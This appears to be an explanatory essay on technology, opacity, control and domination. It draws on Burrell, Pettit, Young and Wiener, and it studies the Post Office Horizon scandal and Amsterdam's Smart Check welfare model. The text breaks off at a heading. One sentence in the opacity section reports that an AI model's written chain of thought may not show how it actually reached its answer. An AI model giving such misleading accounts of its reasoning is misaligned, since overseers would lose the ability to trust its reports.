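# Can people keep technology understandable and under control without creating new forms of oppression?

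## What it means to understand a technology, control it, or be oppressed by it

People have long relied on machines they could not build or repair, but software now also helps decide who gets a loan, which welfare claims an office investigates and how much a driver earns for a trip. British courts convicted people of theft on the evidence of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. An old worry about this reliance is that if people cannot understand or control such systems, they may end up ruled by the systems or by whoever hides behind them, while fully controllable systems could let whoever holds the controls rule everyone else. Artificial intelligence (AI), software for tasks that ordinarily take human judgment, has made this worry more pressing, and quantum computers, which calculate using the physics of very small things, have raised a version of it too.

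"Understand", "control" and "oppression" each carry several meanings, and a good deal of disagreement about technology comes from sliding between them.

### Opacity, explanation and verification

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings, so a car engine may be opaque to most drivers but not to a mechanic. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. The first is secrecy, as when a company hides its code. The second is lack of skill, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is scale, because a program can work on so many variables at once, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even the people who built it cannot follow how it reached a result. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A court order can lift secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing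 skill, but neither helps much with scale.

Neural networks are the main example of opacity from scale. The input to a network, say the pixels of a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer yields an output such as "cat, 93 percent". A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a batch of examples, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The networks behind chatbots have billions of weights or more. An engineer can print out every weight without finding a rule for recognising a cat, because each weight affects many outputs and each output depends on many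 weights. Researchers have matched some parts of large networks with recognisable concepts, but nobody can fully explain how such a network works.

Understanding a system means knowing how it works well enough to predict what it will do in new circumstances. An explanation is narrower, because it only accounts for one particular result, in a form its recipient can use. For example, "your fuel pump is worn" explains a stalled car to its owner, while a wiring diagram does not. A person can have either without the other. The car's owner may not understand how the car works, and a meteorologist who understands the weather may be unable to say why rain fell on one street and missed the next. An explanation can also be wrong. Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, which engineers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not show how the model reached its answer,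 just as a pupil in a mathematics exam can copy an answer from a neighbour and fill in plausible working afterwards.

Verification, checking that a result or claim is correct, often doesn't require understanding how the result was produced. Suppose somebody claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Anyone can check this in a minute with pencil and paper, whether the answer came from a clever method, a lucky guess or a machine that nobody understands. Checking is harder when the work happens out of sight and cannot be redone. Computer scientists use the term "untrusted server" for a remote computer whose operator might return false results, so the customer has to check its answers. A homeowner who hires an unknown surveyor has the same problem, and might test the surveyor's work by including a room she has already measured.

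A person can prove a claim without revealing why it is true. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If you were guessing, you would be right half the time, so your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red. Cryptographers call this kind of procedure a zero-knowledge proof.

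No one can verify most decisions about people the way they can check a multiplication. When an office acts on a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud, no one can yet check whether the prediction is right. Even if it proves correct, that does not settle whether the office should have made it.

Quantum computers make verification pressing for a reason that lies in physics. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of them 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, whose state combines 0 and 1 in proportions given by two numbers a and b, the amplitudes, with |a|² + |b|² = 1. A measurement of the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Afterwards the qubit simply is in the state that the measurement gave, and the original a and b are gone. A set of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and a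 quantum algorithm is a series of steps that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up before the final measurement. Looking midway spoils the cancellation. The smallest example needs one qubit and one operation, the Hadamard gate, which turns 0 into an equal mixture of 0 and 1 with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and turns 1 into a mixture with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Apply the gate twice to a qubit at 0. The amplitude for 1 comes out as ½ − ½ = 0 and the amplitude for 0 as ½ + ½ = 1, so the final measurement always gives 0. Measure the qubit between the two steps, however, and it becomes definitely 0 or definitely 1; the second gate then spreads it out again, and the final result is 0 only half the time. An inspector cannot copy the qubit first and measure the copy either, since quantum theory rules out a device that copies an unknown state. (Engineers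 do measure some things midway to catch errors, but they choose measurements that leave the amplitudes of the calculation alone.)

Neural networks and quantum computers are hard to follow in nearly opposite ways. An engineer can pause a neural network, copy it and read every number in it without knowing what the numbers mean. Physicists know exactly what each step of a quantum computation does, but they cannot look at the state between steps. Burrell's scheme, which she drew up for machine learning, has no category for this second problem.

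### Control, domination, oppression and autonomy

Control is the power to direct, change or stop a system, and the term is vague unless it is clear who holds that power. The driver of a leased car controls the steering, while the leasing company may be able to immobilise the car remotely. "Human control of AI" can likewise mean control by the user, the manufacturer, the employer or the state, which may want very different things.

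Human oversight means that a person reviews a system's outputs and can reject them, as a pharmacist reviews a prescription and can refuse to fill it. Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who is able and obliged to change it. A motorist can contest a parking fine by taking it to a tribunal, but not by ringing a helpline whose staff can only log the call. Both oversight and contestation matter at work, where firms increasingly practise algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, price, monitor or end people's work. A program that draws up a supermarket's weekly rota is a mild example.

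*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) takes its definition of domination from *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit, 1996): one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The power to interfere is enough, even if it is never used. Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on this idea, which he calls republican after a tradition that goes back to Rome. The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. If freedom is merely the absence of interference, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to Isaiah Berlin, this slave counts as free. Pettit takes that as a refutation, because the master could interfere at any time, and the slave, who knows it, watches the master's mood and adjusts his behaviour. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) describes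 the strategy this way: slavery is the plainest case of unfreedom, so a theory that cannot account for it has failed. Pettit also gives an example of interference without domination, in which a friend locks an alcoholic's drinks cupboard and the alcoholic may be grateful.

Defenders of the older view, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that they can explain the slave's position. A master who would punish insolence already removes the slave's option of doing as he pleases without showing deference. This philosophical dispute matters less for technology than one might expect, because both sides accept that power can restrict people before anyone exercises it.

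Oppression is a different wrong. It originally meant tyranny by a ruling group. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, first published in the late 1980s, describes how the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s widened the word to cover systematic disadvantage that comes from norms, habits and institutional rules, often without anyone intending it. For example, a wheelchair user is disadvantaged in a town where the shops, buses and offices all have steps, even if each designer only followed the usual practice. The people who keep such a structure going are, as Young puts it, "usually simply doing their jobs or living their lives", so removing a ruler will not end it. She does not deny that individuals also do deliberate harm, or that some groups gain from the disadvantage of others.

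Young divides oppression into five forms. An Oxford University Press summary of her essay describes exploitation as the transfer of the results of one group's labour to benefit another. Marginalization shuts people out of the labour market and much of social life. Powerlessness means taking orders and rarely giving them. Cultural imperialism treats the dominant group's experience as the norm and everyone else's as a deviation from it. Violence counts as oppression when members of a group live knowing that others may attack them for belonging to it. Most of these forms can operate through software unchanged. A face-recognition program that works well only on the kinds of faces its makers had available is a fair example of cultural imperialism.

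Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on their own judgments and plans. A patient exercises it when she decides on an operation after hearing the risks, but not when the surgeon hides them from her, even if the operation goes well.

Domination, oppression and the loss of autonomy often occur together, but each can occur alone. Imagine a warehouse with a computerised rota. In one version, the owner can cut anyone's shifts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. He never does, he would treat every group alike, and the workers still make their own plans. This is domination without oppression or a loss of autonomy. In a second version, the workers own the warehouse, vote on the rota's rules and can appeal to an elected panel. One rule reserves the best shifts for people who were available every evening of the past year, so people who look after children, mostly women, get the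 worst shifts. The panel always applies the rule correctly. If most employers in the region have a similar rule, this is oppression in Young's sense, even though nobody holds unchecked power. In a third version, a worker has followed the suggestions of her own planning app about work, meals and friends for so long that she no longer forms a view of what she wants. She can delete the app whenever she likes, no one dominates her and her group suffers no disadvantage, but she has lost some of her autonomy.

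### The question before AI

The mathematician Norbert Wiener helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that people get the information they need to intervene only after the action is over. Anyone who starts such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He discussed a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that improved with practice until it could beat Samuel. He also compared the machine to a slave, whose owner wants the slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and observed that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

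Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born social critic, worried about what a tool does to the people around it even when it works as planned, whereas Wiener worried about what the machine itself would do. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich called a tool convivial if people can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for their own purposes. The telephone is convivial because the caller decides whom to call and what to say. Large industrial systems tend to leave such choices to their designers, and they can crowd out the alternatives until nobody can do without them. Illich's example was the car in Los Angeles, where the city's layout had made it nearly impossible to get around on foot.

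Langdon Winner, a political theorist, asked in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) whether machines can settle political questions without a vote. Critics including the sociologist Bernward Joerges have cast doubt on his most famous example, that Robert Moses ordered low parkway bridges to keep buses with poor and Black passengers away from Long Island's beaches. The tomato harvester is a better example. Researchers at the University of California developed it, only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not attribute this to a plot. He also argued that some technologies require a particular form of rule, such as the strict chain of command that a state needs if it keeps atomic bombs.

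David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why societies so often notice such effects too late. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, laws and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. He advised societies to prefer technologies that they can still correct after making a mistake. This gives a reason besides fairness to avoid systems that nobody can follow, since their faults stay hidden for longer.

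### Whether automation removes domination or relocates it

Together, these ideas pose a dilemma. If nobody controls a system, people are subject to it and Wiener's warning applies, but if somebody does control it, everyone else may be subject to that person, as a slave is to a kindly master. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US government over military use of Anthropic's models is largely about who should have that control.

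Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, think that automation can loosen the dilemma, at least inside government. They start from Pettit's own remedy for domination, the rule of law. An official has to decide whether a law fits a case and what follows from it, and to that extent the citizen depends on the official's will. Pettit considers such discretion harmless if citizens can contest the decision, have good reason to trust the official, share equally in making the law, and can accept the reasons behind it. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this, because courts often defer to the police officer under a vague standard such as "reasonable suspicion", and a person whom the officer has just searched is unlikely to feel free of that officer's will. In their view, software has no will for citizens to depend on, and it applies the same rule to everybody, so nobody needs to seek its favor.

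The history of Dutch student grants partly supports them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once set each grant by personal judgment. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Computers took over step by step from the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Later the proposal became the decision, and an official looked at a file only if the student objected, so chance observations such as the car no longer affected the initial decision. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies, where the legal quality of decisions improved greatly once expert systems fully supported them.

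However, the same article, published twenty years before Sparks and Jayaram wrote, contains the best reply to them. Discretion moved from officials in the grants office to the people who turned the statute into software, who had to define vague terms, choose categories and link databases. When these designers translated the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, they picked one reading of the law, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's reading affects all applicants on the same day, while an official's whim affects them one at a time, and few applicants will know that the designer had a choice.

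American examiners who assess disability claims for the Social Security Administration use a program called eCAT. The legal standard has stayed the same, but Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* reports that the software fixes the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. It also reports that the agency once changed the software so that examiners could not, even by accident, base a determination on one particular rule. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation from Delft, attributes developers' domination of users to the way decision-making power is distributed, the technical limits of AI systems and the social structures behind both.

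Sparks and Jayaram anticipated the objection that software is merely a tool of whoever commissions it. They answer that a general rule set in advance is still better than a ruler deciding each case at will, since people can at least learn the rule and plan around it. But they concede that this is not enough. On their account, automation reduces domination if representatives of the people put the system in place, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm that meets none of these conditions just carries out the bankers' will.

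That concession makes the argument much more modest than it first looks. The conditions all concern the people around the software, and a human bureaucracy that met them would already be much less dominating. Automation adds protection against the mood and prejudice of the official at the desk, which is worth having. But people can know where they stand only if somebody can state the rule and the rule stays the same. A trained neural network may contain no rule that anyone could state, and an owner can replace software overnight. Removing an official's will also does nothing about oppression in Young's sense, because the warehouse rota with its evening rule would burden the same people however impartially a computer applied it. Sparks and Jayaram themselves are uneasy about their conclusion. A citizen can blame or resent an official, who may feel it and act differently, whereas software leaves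 the citizen with a designer who can often say, sometimes truthfully, that he could not have foreseen the case.

### Four questions

Whether a system is tolerable or dominating therefore depends on who can do what. Four questions help establish this. Their answers can differ within one simple system, as they do for the Dutch speeding fine, which Bovens and Zouridis followed through the same years.

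1. Who can understand the system? Almost any driver can grasp a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit.
2. Who can check what it does? A camera photographs the number plate, so there is a record to compare with the fine, for anyone who can get hold of it.
3. Who can stop or change it? Before 1990 a police officer at the roadside could let a driver off with a warning. Since then that power has rested with lawmakers and the people who run the network of computers.
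4. Who can contest the outcome and obtain redress, that is, have the wrong put right? A driver may appeal to the public prosecutor, and an official then looks at the case for the first time. But the prosecutor, who could once reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, no longer has that power, and in the early years the collection agency did not even print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

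## The Post Office's Horizon software and the people convicted on its evidence

The speeding driver has a photograph to check the fine against, but the people British courts convicted on evidence from Horizon rarely had anything similar. Most were subpostmasters, self-employed people who run local post offices under contract to the state-owned Post Office, often at the back of a village shop. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999.

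Horizon kept each branch's accounts. Whenever counter staff sold stamps, paid out a pension or took money for a bill, they entered the transaction, and Horizon updated its figure for the cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and typed in the total. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Theft causes a shortfall, but so does giving a customer too much change or an error in Horizon's figure, and recounting the cash does not show which of these happened.

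### One pouch of cash, recorded four times

In 2017 more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office as a group, led by Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Llandudno. The High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability on 16 December 2019 in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). Mr Justice Fraser found numerous problems with the system and decided in the subpostmasters' favour, as their barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), recount in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*.

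One Horizon fault is named after Dalmellington, a small town in Ayrshire, where it came to light in October 2015. The branch there also ran an outreach service, a part-time counter in another place, and sent it cash in a sealed pouch with a barcode. The clerk at the outreach counter scanned the barcode on a pouch containing £8,000 and pressed Enter to accept the delivery. The screen should then have cleared but didn't, so the clerk pressed Enter three more times, and Horizon recorded each press as a new delivery. Its cash figure rose by £32,000 when only £8,000 had arrived, so the counter appeared to be £24,000 short, although nobody had taken any money.

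Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 such duplicates going back to 2010. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected 108 of them, and the Post Office relied heavily on checks of this kind in court. The checks deserve some credit, because anyone comparing the two branches' records could easily see that a pouch had left one branch once and arrived at the other four times. But for five years people had corrected the duplicates without tracing them to the software. If the checks missed an error, the branch also depended on the Post Office to look for it, even though the Post Office was demanding the money.

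### What a subpostmaster could see

A subpostmaster could print the branch's transactions for the past few weeks and check them by hand. She might notice an error such as a pouch listed four times, but many faults left no such trace at the branch, and she could not see the records that would have shown them. Fujitsu held the full audit data, and its engineers kept a Known Error Log describing faults they had found and how to recognise them. The engineers could also insert entries into a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. Helpline staff often told callers that nobody else was having trouble, and the callers had no way to find out that this was untrue.

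The standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally pursued them for any shortfall. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon let them pay the missing sum or accept it as a debt, but not dispute it. A branch that did not close its accounts could not go on trading normally, so some subpostmasters declared cash they did not have, hoping the error would turn up later. This was false accounting, a crime in itself and easier to prove than theft.

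Asking for an investigation did not necessarily help. In an earlier ruling in the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge, Fraser, considered the case of Mrs Stubbs. The Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation of her shortfalls, but neither she nor the MP ever saw a result. On the material before the court, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", which Fraser refused to call an investigation in any normal sense of the word.

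Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, published the first volume of its final report on 8 July 2025. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports his finding that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that the version of Horizon used until 2010 could make errors. A number of employees also knew of bugs in its successor. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports from the same volume that Fujitsu's employees knew the system suffered from "bugs, errors and defects". Williams concluded that the Post Office nonetheless maintained, for all practical purposes, the fiction that the data was always accurate.

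### How the law came to presume that the computer was right

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reprinted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once required prosecutors, and anyone else relying on a computer-produced document, to show two things before a court could admit it. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any malfunction had not affected the document.

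In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacement. It thought the test was increasingly impractical as computers grew more complex, and it relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in the Solicitors Journal, reports that the Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Commission's consultation. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000.

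The courts then fell back on an older presumption from judge-made common law. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, quotes the Commission's version, in which a court will presume, without evidence to the contrary, that "mechanical instruments" were in order at the relevant time. The Commission meant this to include computers. Judges had earlier applied the presumption to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. A broken speedometer tends to be wrong on every journey, so somebody notices, but software can handle a million transactions correctly and fail on the next because a clerk pressed a key at an unusual moment. The Dalmellington fault was neither immediately obvious nor caused by wrong data, since the barcode and the amount were both right.

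As a result, the legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, the defendant once again had to show that the computer was not working correctly. In principle this burden is light. The Ministry of Justice says that a defendant need only show that the software *may* have malfunctioned, and the party relying on it must then prove that it worked. The prosecution must still prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. But to raise doubt about the software, a subpostmaster needed records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had, and she could hardly ask for the right ones without already knowing the fault she needed them to identify.

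The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch at West Byfleet in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers instructed a computer expert and repeatedly asked for material that would let him look for faults in Horizon, but they did not get all of it. A jury convicted her in October 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Around the time of her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a fault that could make a branch's accounts look balanced at the counter while the central records still showed a discrepancy. In meeting notes that Misra's defence did not have, they listed the risks of telling branches about the fault, including the possible effect on legal cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's data.

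It is debatable how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. A journal article, *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024), argues that proper disclosure would have prevented them, whichever side had to prove that Horizon worked. This argument has merit. Prosecutors already had a duty to hand over material that might undermine their case, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Section 69 had also been fairly easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills, and a Fujitsu employee could presumably have vouched for Horizon.

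Between 1992 and 2000, some branches used an older program called Capture, which ran on single computers. The consultancy Kroll concluded in 2024 that Capture, like Horizon, was probably faulty, as Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*. Section 69 was in force for nearly all the years Capture was in use, yet the Post Office still prosecuted people over shortfalls in branches that used it. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned on the issue, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 such cases. The first was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

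The Post Office's concealment did more harm than the presumption, but the presumption made the concealment easier to keep up. Under section 69, the Post Office would have had to produce a witness in each contested case to say that Horizon had been working, and the defence could have cross-examined that witness about faults in other branches. Without section 69, the Post Office did not have to say anything about whether Horizon had been working unless the defendant already had evidence of a fault.

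### Convictions, deaths and redress

Around 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. City AM reports that only 50 to 60 escaped conviction and that 236 went to prison. Other reports put the number of convictions at more than 700. Counts vary partly because the Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself, while public prosecutors brought the rest. The Post Office used the right of any person or company in England and Wales to start a private prosecution, so it was often the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same case. That arrangement was dangerous, but it cannot fully explain the wrongful convictions, because innocent people were also convicted in Scotland, where an independent public prosecutor relied on the same evidence.

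The inquiry's first volume found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through. Six of the 13 were former subpostmasters, according to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and 10 had attempted it. Many more lost their homes, businesses or marriages, including people who never went to court but paid the Post Office out of their savings.

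Individual appeals moved slowly. In January 2024 an ITV drama about Bates made the affair a national scandal, and in May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without requiring anyone to appeal. Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards. Legislatures very rarely overturn criminal verdicts in bulk, but Parliament did so because many of the victims would have died before their cases could be reviewed one at a time. Even so, according to Hansard, Beamish told the Lords in February 2026 that a Northumberland postmistress prosecuted in 1998 had received the letter overturning her conviction only the previous Saturday.

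Compensation has also come late. The Post Office settled the Bates case in December 2019 for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. It had spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the claim, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Government schemes had since paid out more than £1 billion by June 2025. By 30 September 2026 they had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and settled 87 percent of claims. People with Horizon convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply.

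Williams criticised the "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" of the Post Office and its advisers in making offers. One of his 19 recommendations asked ministers to say publicly what they meant by "full and fair" redress. Without a definition, it is hard for claimants to contest whether an offer is fair. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) reproduces the definition he proposed, that claimants should get what a civil court in England and Wales would award them.

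No one at the Post Office or Fujitsu has yet stood trial over the affair. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that police are focusing on 15 suspects, have interviewed 12 of them under caution and expected to have files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028. They will set out a new timetable after the inquiry publishes its remaining findings, which may assign blame. The inquiry had not published them by autumn 2026, and UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which relays a BBC report, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

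### What should replace the presumption

The presumption that computers work correctly is defended mainly because it saves time and money. Almost every criminal case includes some computer evidence, such as phone records or speed camera readings, and most of it is right. If prosecutors had to prove that every device was reliable, a guilty driver could delay a simple trial by demanding that an engineer testify. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Computer-Generated Evidence*, accepts that the presumption is outdated but thinks that fully reversing it would waste scarce court time. The firm would instead have judges examine computer evidence more closely when there are signs of error.

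That is sensible, but Horizon's victims had trouble producing such signs. The experts whose recommendations IALS published propose a better, two-stage approach. The party relying on the computer would first routinely hand over basic evidence of how well the system has worked, including its log of known errors and any audits. If this material raises no concerns, the court could accept the computer evidence without a long technical inquiry. If it shows a relevant problem, the party would have to prove that the problem did not affect the evidence in the case. Most of the cost would then fall on organisations that should be keeping such records anyway. The proposal still depends on honest disclosure, so it needs penalties for withholding a log, but a judge can notice a missing log more easily than an undisclosed bug.

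In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The Ministry would also leave out breathalyser readings, which don't fit this distinction because a breathalyser calculates its result. A better reason to exempt them is that the Home Office has to approve each model before the police can use its readings as evidence, whereas nobody outside the Post Office and Fujitsu had to approve Horizon. Peers who had campaigned for a change were frustrated, and one called the consultation "a backward step" in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the Ministry was still promising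 on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti tried to speed up reform by proposing an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). On 10 March Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that after meeting the minister he expected her to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, rather than through legislation. He pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could make her case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence.

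The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) includes an item that looks like a step in that direction, on rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility" where evidence comes from a computer. Such rules could help if they made prosecutors produce error logs early. But encouraging compliance with existing conditions is a modest aim, since the Post Office broke a disclosure duty that already bound it.

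### Ordinary software

Horizon was large and badly made in places, but it was conventional accounting software. Fujitsu's engineers could read its code and diagnose its faults, and the subpostmasters' expert in the Bates case could trace many of them once he had the error logs. In Burrell's terms, the opacity came mostly from secrecy, which the legal presumption that computers work correctly supported. Most subpostmasters also lacked the skill to read an error log, but a defendant can hire an expert to do so if the court makes the other side produce the log and somebody pays the expert.

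Those conditions first held when more than 500 people pooled their claims and found outside funding. Until then, the Post Office was both demanding the money and in charge of checking Horizon and ordering changes to it. It could end a subpostmaster's contract or prosecute her, and it controlled most of the evidence she would need to challenge it. This was domination in Pettit's sense, even in branches where Horizon added up correctly.

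## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair and transparent welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing software to pick out doubtful welfare applications. The city tried to be open about it, unlike the Post Office, which concealed Horizon's faults while prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence. Amsterdam chose a model that people could read, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients and gave its code to journalists who asked for it. It wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal that came to light in the same year.

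### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax office pays it in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the difference afterwards. From 2013 the office used a risk model to score each claim, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. For at least part of this time, one of the model's inputs was whether the parent had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials had also searched by nationality when they suspected organised fraud.

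A review of a claim could ruin a parent because the recovery rules were harsh. A parent who could not produce a receipt, or had not paid her full share of the childcare bill, could lose the benefit for the whole year and owe tens of thousands of euros. If the tax office decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refused to let her pay in instalments. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law.

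Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty (2023) concludes that a discriminatory algorithm helped to cause the scandal. The algorithm was not the only cause, because the tax office also pursued whole groups of parents who had used the same childminding agency, and under gentler rules a wrongly flagged parent would usually have faced only some paperwork.

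### A model that people could read

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted software called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

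Smart Check was an interpretable model, which means that its form is simple enough for a person to trace how each input affects the result. The particular type is called an explainable boosting machine. Training draws a separate curve for each input, and the curve shows how many points each possible value adds to the score or takes off it. The model then adds up the points:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

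Here x₁ to x₁₅ are fifteen facts about the applicant, f₁ to f₁₅ are the curves, and b is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Models of this type can also include terms for pairs of inputs. The model converts s into a risk score between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, according to the published methodology, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training program builds the curves by adjusting one slightly to reduce the remaining error, then the next, and repeating the cycle many times. If an applicant scored 0.6, anyone can read off the curves how many points each fact contributed, which nobody can do with the weights of a large neural network.

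The model's inputs included the applicant's assets, any earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, the public entry for Smart Check, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision. The city also trained its staff not to trust the model too readily.

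The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. City employees had decided which of those cases counted as "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If employees had treated some groups more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The past cases also differed from ordinary applications, because more than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

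Officials could not tell whether the model was fair just by reading it. An official could study all fifteen curves, find nothing about nationality, and still not know whether people with foreign passports tended to have more addresses on file. Checking whether the model is fair requires comparing its results for different groups, which takes data on the characteristics the model leaves out.

### What welfare recipients said

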